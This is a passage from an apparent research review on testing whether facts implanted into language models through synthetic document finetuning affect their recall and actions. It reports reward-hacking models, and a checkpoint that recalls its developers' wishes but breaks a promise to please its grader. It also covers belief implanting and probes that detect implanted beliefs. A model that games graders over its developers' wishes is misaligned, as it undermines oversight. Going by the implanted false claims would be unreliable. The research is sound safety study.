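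One SDF model was inconsistent in a similar way. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Someone who gave it only the criticism task would have concluded that the training had failed.

Recall can also stay the same while deeper use of a fact changes. Slocum and colleagues compared varied documents with rewordings of the universe context. Variety helped a lot in indirect tests but barely changed the answers to direct questions, so an experimenter who asked only direct questions would have rated the two kinds of corpus about equal.

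### What counts as acting in these tests

The high scores on tasks need careful interpretation because the researchers excluded responses that fit neither the false claim nor the truth. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a smart oven. Ten set the temperature to 450°F, as the false claim recommends, none set it to the correct 350°F, and 90 let the user choose. The model would score 100%, although the claim affected only ten programs. This scoring is reasonable for measuring which of two claims a model believes, but it doesn't measure how often the model recalls the false claim during a task.

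A task can also strongly hint at the implanted claim. One such claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The matching task is to improve a trading algorithm, and its prompt includes the observation that traders seem to cluster orders around "percentage-based retracement levels". In the published transcripts, the SDF model proposes Fibonacci levels and puts them in its code. The AlphaEdit model also proposes them, but only in a plan, and the researchers label its answer as not using the claim. Fibonacci levels are a common tool in market analysis, so proposing them is weak evidence that a model learned anything new.

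The SDF model also cites the 2018 research of Dr Elena Marconi, whom the researchers invented for the universe context. This citation is much better evidence that the synthetic documents influenced the answer, but it shows only recall. The choice of levels is the closest thing to an action, and the model might have made the same choice without training on those documents. A better task would call for a choice that few models make without that training, like the 450°F in the cake claim.

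Slocum and colleagues also tested implanted claims with a probe, a classifier trained on Llama's activations for ordinary true and false statements. The probe mostly classified the false claims as true and the corresponding true ones as false, whether the claims were implanted by SDF or by prompting. Prompted models often drop a claim when challenged, so passing this probe doesn't show that a model will stand by the claim or act on it.

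A stricter version used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, plus 20 facts that the researchers had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the false claims implanted by SDF, but it missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. Detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the researchers suspect that the probe picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

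### Facts about the model itself

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests situational knowledge. Some of its questions ask a model for facts about itself, while others give instructions that it can follow only by using such facts. An invented example is "Reply in French if you are a language model and in Dutch if you are a person". A model that says it is a language model when asked, but replies to this instruction in Dutch, has recalled the fact without acting on it.

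The published scores are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current systems. The dataset also can't show where a model's knowledge came from. A model may call itself a language model because its developers trained it on that answer, so an experimenter who wants to trace the knowledge to particular documents needs to control the training.

### When a model knows the answer and gives another

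A recall test is also a test of behaviour, since the model has to choose what to answer. Højmark and colleagues took a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and finetuned it on documents in which EU law prefers list comprehensions and the leadership prefers for-loops. The model then answered questions about the leadership's preference correctly almost every time, but was right about EU law only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two styles.

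They repeated the test and sorted 312 answers about EU law by what the model did:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave EU law's preference, without comparing the two parties | 13% |
| Recalled both preferences and answered correctly | 18% |
| Recalled both, then gave the leadership's style to please the leadership | 18% |
| Recalled both, compared the styles and chose the wrong one | 5% |
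| Swapped the two preferences | 33% |
| Answered about the leadership only | 11% |

In the top four rows, which add up to 54%, the model correctly stated EU law's preference at some point, even if its final answer was wrong. A score of 27% or 31% therefore understates what the model had learned. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the fact and that its loyalty to the leadership distorted its answers.

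Retraining the model on the EU law documents alone raised recall to 100%. Two other models with poor recall improved in the same way, from 53% to 100% and from 71% to 99%. This shows that the documents can teach the facts, but not that the models trained on both sets had learned them properly, so the 33% of answers that swapped the preferences could reflect real confusion.

The 99% also excludes 23 of the 96 responses from one of Redwood's reward-hacking models. In those 23, the model tried to look up the preference in a repository or on the web instead of answering from memory, though neither source was available.

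Each of the three models trained to please a party had the best recall for that party's preferences. Researchers commonly check recall first and drop models that fail, but dropping models because they recall the other side's preferences badly could remove those with the strongest loyalties, which the experiment is designed to detect.

### Facts that don't come up during the task

*Salience* is how readily a model recalls a learned fact without being asked about it. A direct question about a grader's preferred style mentions the grader and the choice of style, but a request for a Python function mentions neither, so the model has to recall the grader unprompted. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models answered direct questions about the implanted facts reliably but often didn't bring them up while coding.

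A direct recall test would have missed how their o3 checkpoints differed in mentioning learned preferences during tasks. When asked directly, all four recalled the grader's preference nearly perfectly, and recall of the other party's preference didn't change systematically with training. But the early checkpoint rarely mentioned the learned preferences while working on the ten added sets of tasks. Even among the 20% of responses with the longest reasoning, it mentioned one in about 1% of cases, compared with 11% for the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint's mentions were also usually more accurate. On a task about checking a long document, for example, the share that matched the training documents rose from 75% to 95%.

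The models also recalled some parties' preferences far more than others'. On the four original sets of tasks, their reasoning was almost entirely about the grader, with close to zero mentions of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. In many responses the model may have thought of only one preference, so a positive gap in the previous section doesn't necessarily mean that it weighed two and sided with the grader. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that graders reward single quotes, doesn't recall that the leadership wants double quotes, and uses single quotes.

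Højmark and colleagues might reply that thinking of the grader first is part of what makes a model reward-seeking. This is plausible and fits their finding that models recall their own party best. But a model that follows the only preference it remembers may not be willing to override its developers when it remembers both. Their check on responses with correct recall doesn't settle this, because it included any response that correctly recalled at least one party's preference. Comparing only responses that mention both preferences would be a better test, though there may be very few.

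In at least one transcript from the promise-breaking task, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as a serious failure, then reasons about what the grader will accept and breaks its promise. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often it does.

Low salience isn't only a problem of memory, since models also tended to ignore preferences written in the prompt until told to consider them.

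### Making a fact come up more often

Slocum and colleagues added their marker and web text to solve the opposite problem, in which a model mentions a learned fact where it is irrelevant. Without them, a model that had learned that a drug for the nerve disease ALS did unusually well in trials mentioned the drug when giving advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy.

They train the model to predict the text that follows the marker, but not the marker itself. The model learns to bring up the claim mainly after the marker, which the test prompt doesn't contain. An experimenter who wants the fact to come up in a coding task can leave out the marker, the web text or both, as Højmark and colleagues did.

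If the model still doesn't recall the fact, the experimenter can try two stronger remedies, writing documents about situations like the one in the test or placing the test prompts at the start of the training documents. The table compares all four remedies, using Pangolin.

| Remedy | What changes in the training data | Does it add a cue to the test? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | The documents no longer begin with a special tag | No | The fact comes up where it isn't relevant |
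| No web text | The model trains only on the synthetic documents | No | A general shift towards the topic |
| Closer documents | "Pangolin answers weather questions in German" | Yes, the topic of weather | The model connects German with weather |
| Test prompts in the documents | "What's the weather like?" comes before a description of Pangolin | Yes, the whole question | The model connects German with that exact question |

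Leaving out the marker or the web text adds no hint of the fact to the test prompt. But it causes a stronger general change to the model, which Minder and colleagues could detect even on unrelated text. Researchers can measure this change with a control model trained using the same recipe.

The other two remedies bring back the cues that the test was meant to exclude. If the training documents connect weather questions with Pangolin's German, a weather question becomes a reminder of the German. The prompt still doesn't mention German, so a German reply would count as out-of-context use in a broad sense. But the model no longer has to work out that a general fact about Pangolin applies to this question, because the experimenter put that link in the training data.

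Putting the test prompts in the training documents can raise recall a great deal, but it doesn't work on every model, and some models begin to write like web documents and become worse assistants. It is also close to training on the test. The documents omit the answers, so the model can't copy them, but it has seen every question next to the fact needed to answer it.

Whether a reminder in the prompt matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. In Berglund and colleagues' safety-test scenario, the main difficulty is recognising the test unaided, and putting the test prompt next to the description removes that difficulty. Højmark and colleagues study whom a model tries to please once it has a certain belief, so a reminder is acceptable if both copies of a contrastive pair get the same one and the documents treat the two parties equally.

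An experimenter who uses either of these remedies can leave some test prompts out of the documents to check whether the effect extends beyond the prompts the model has seen. Suppose the documents contain half of the test prompts, and the model replies in German to 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. Most of the effect would then depend on having seen the exact questions. If the figures were 60% and 55%, the reminders would have made the fact easier to use in general. The withheld prompts should also cover other topics, since the link between weather and German would still make German replies more likely on new questions about the weather.

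### When the model writes the fact down

A reasoning model often states a learned fact in its chain of thought before acting on it. After that, the fact is in the model's context, and the model uses it like any other information there. Only the first step, in which the model recalls the fact from training and writes it down, is out of context.

Models can mistake their own recall for part of the prompt. In the promise-breaking transcript, the late checkpoint introduces what it remembers about the leadership with "From the scenario description earlier", although the prompt contained no such description. The reward-hacking model that wondered about a "red herring" called its learned beliefs about the grader "instructions". This weakens one advantage of training over prompting, because a fact that a model has written down and takes for an instruction could arouse the same suspicion as one that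 the experimenter put in the prompt.

Once a model has written a claim, it also tends to keep to it. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, then had it reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the claims. The model switched between the false claim and the truth in at most 10% of its responses, so the version it writes first probably determines its answer.

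Experimenters can forbid written reasoning, allow it, or allow it and record when it mentions the fact. These choices support different conclusions:

| Written reasoning | What a success shows | What a null result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The model can use the fact without writing it down | It never learned the fact, can't use it silently, or has no inclination to act on it |
| Allowed | The fact affected the output, perhaps through written recall | It never learned the fact, didn't think of it, or has no inclination to act on it |
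| Allowed and scored | The fact affected the output, and the records show whether this happened mainly when the model mentioned it | If it mentioned the fact often, probably no inclination to act; if rarely, the same possibilities as when reasoning is allowed |

Forbidding written reasoning before the answer fits Berglund and colleagues' concern about reasoning that monitors can't read. But a model may then fail even though it knows the facts. Balesni and colleagues' models, for example, could combine invented facts from separate documents only when they reasoned in writing. Answering immediately is also an unusual condition for a model trained to reason at length.

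Allowing written reasoning is better for studying what a model wants, since it doesn't matter how the model gets from the belief to the action. Scoring it as well costs little, and shows how much of the effect occurs when the model mentions the fact. Suppose each copy in a contrastive pair mentions the fact in a share *r* of its responses. If the gap between the copies is *g*_w in those responses and *g*_n in the rest, the overall gap is

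*G* = *r* · *g*_w + (1 − *r*) · *g*_n

With *r* = 20%, *g*_w = 80 points and *g*_n = 4 points, *G* is 16 + 3.2 = 19.2 points, most of which would come from responses that mention the fact. *G* would also be 19.2 points if the gap were 19.2 points in both groups, which would suggest that mentioning the fact makes no difference.

Comparing responses that mention the fact with those that don't is descriptive and can't establish cause, because the experimenter doesn't control when the model writes the fact down. Harder tasks might lead the model both to reason more and to think about graders more, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Written reasoning can also mislead, since a model may quote a rule and ignore it, as Baines and colleagues saw, or use a fact without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about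 its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Editing the reasoning would give stronger evidence. An experimenter could insert "The grader prefers single quotes" at the start of an untrained copy's reasoning and measure how often it then uses single quotes. If it responds as strongly as the trained copy does after recalling the same fact, training probably contributed little beyond the recall. Deleting the sentence from the trained copy's reasoning and letting the model continue would show how much of the effect remains. However, the untrained copy might not treat the inserted sentence as true, and the trained copy might write the deleted one again.

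### How much a null result can tell

If a model acts on a fact only when it writes the fact down, *g*_n is zero and the gap can't be larger than *r*, however strong the model's tendency to please the grader. In the promise-breaking task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned what it had learned about error handling in only about 1% of responses, and almost never wrote code that catches errors. With about 300 responses per copy, the largest possible effect would be about three responses, too few to distinguish from chance. Højmark and colleagues suggest low recall as a plausible reason the style didn't change, but they don't know why recall was so low for this model and task.

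The same model mentioned what it had learned about comprehensions in about 12% of responses, so a null result on that style would be somewhat more informative. In the reward-hacking version of Kimi, the figure fell to about 1%. A smaller gap in this version could therefore mean that it was less inclined to satisfy the grader or that it recalled the grader less often.

A null result is most informative when the model mentions the fact in most responses, recalls it correctly and can do what the fact calls for, but still behaves like the control. Otherwise, an experimenter can report only that the fact had no detectable effect in that task.
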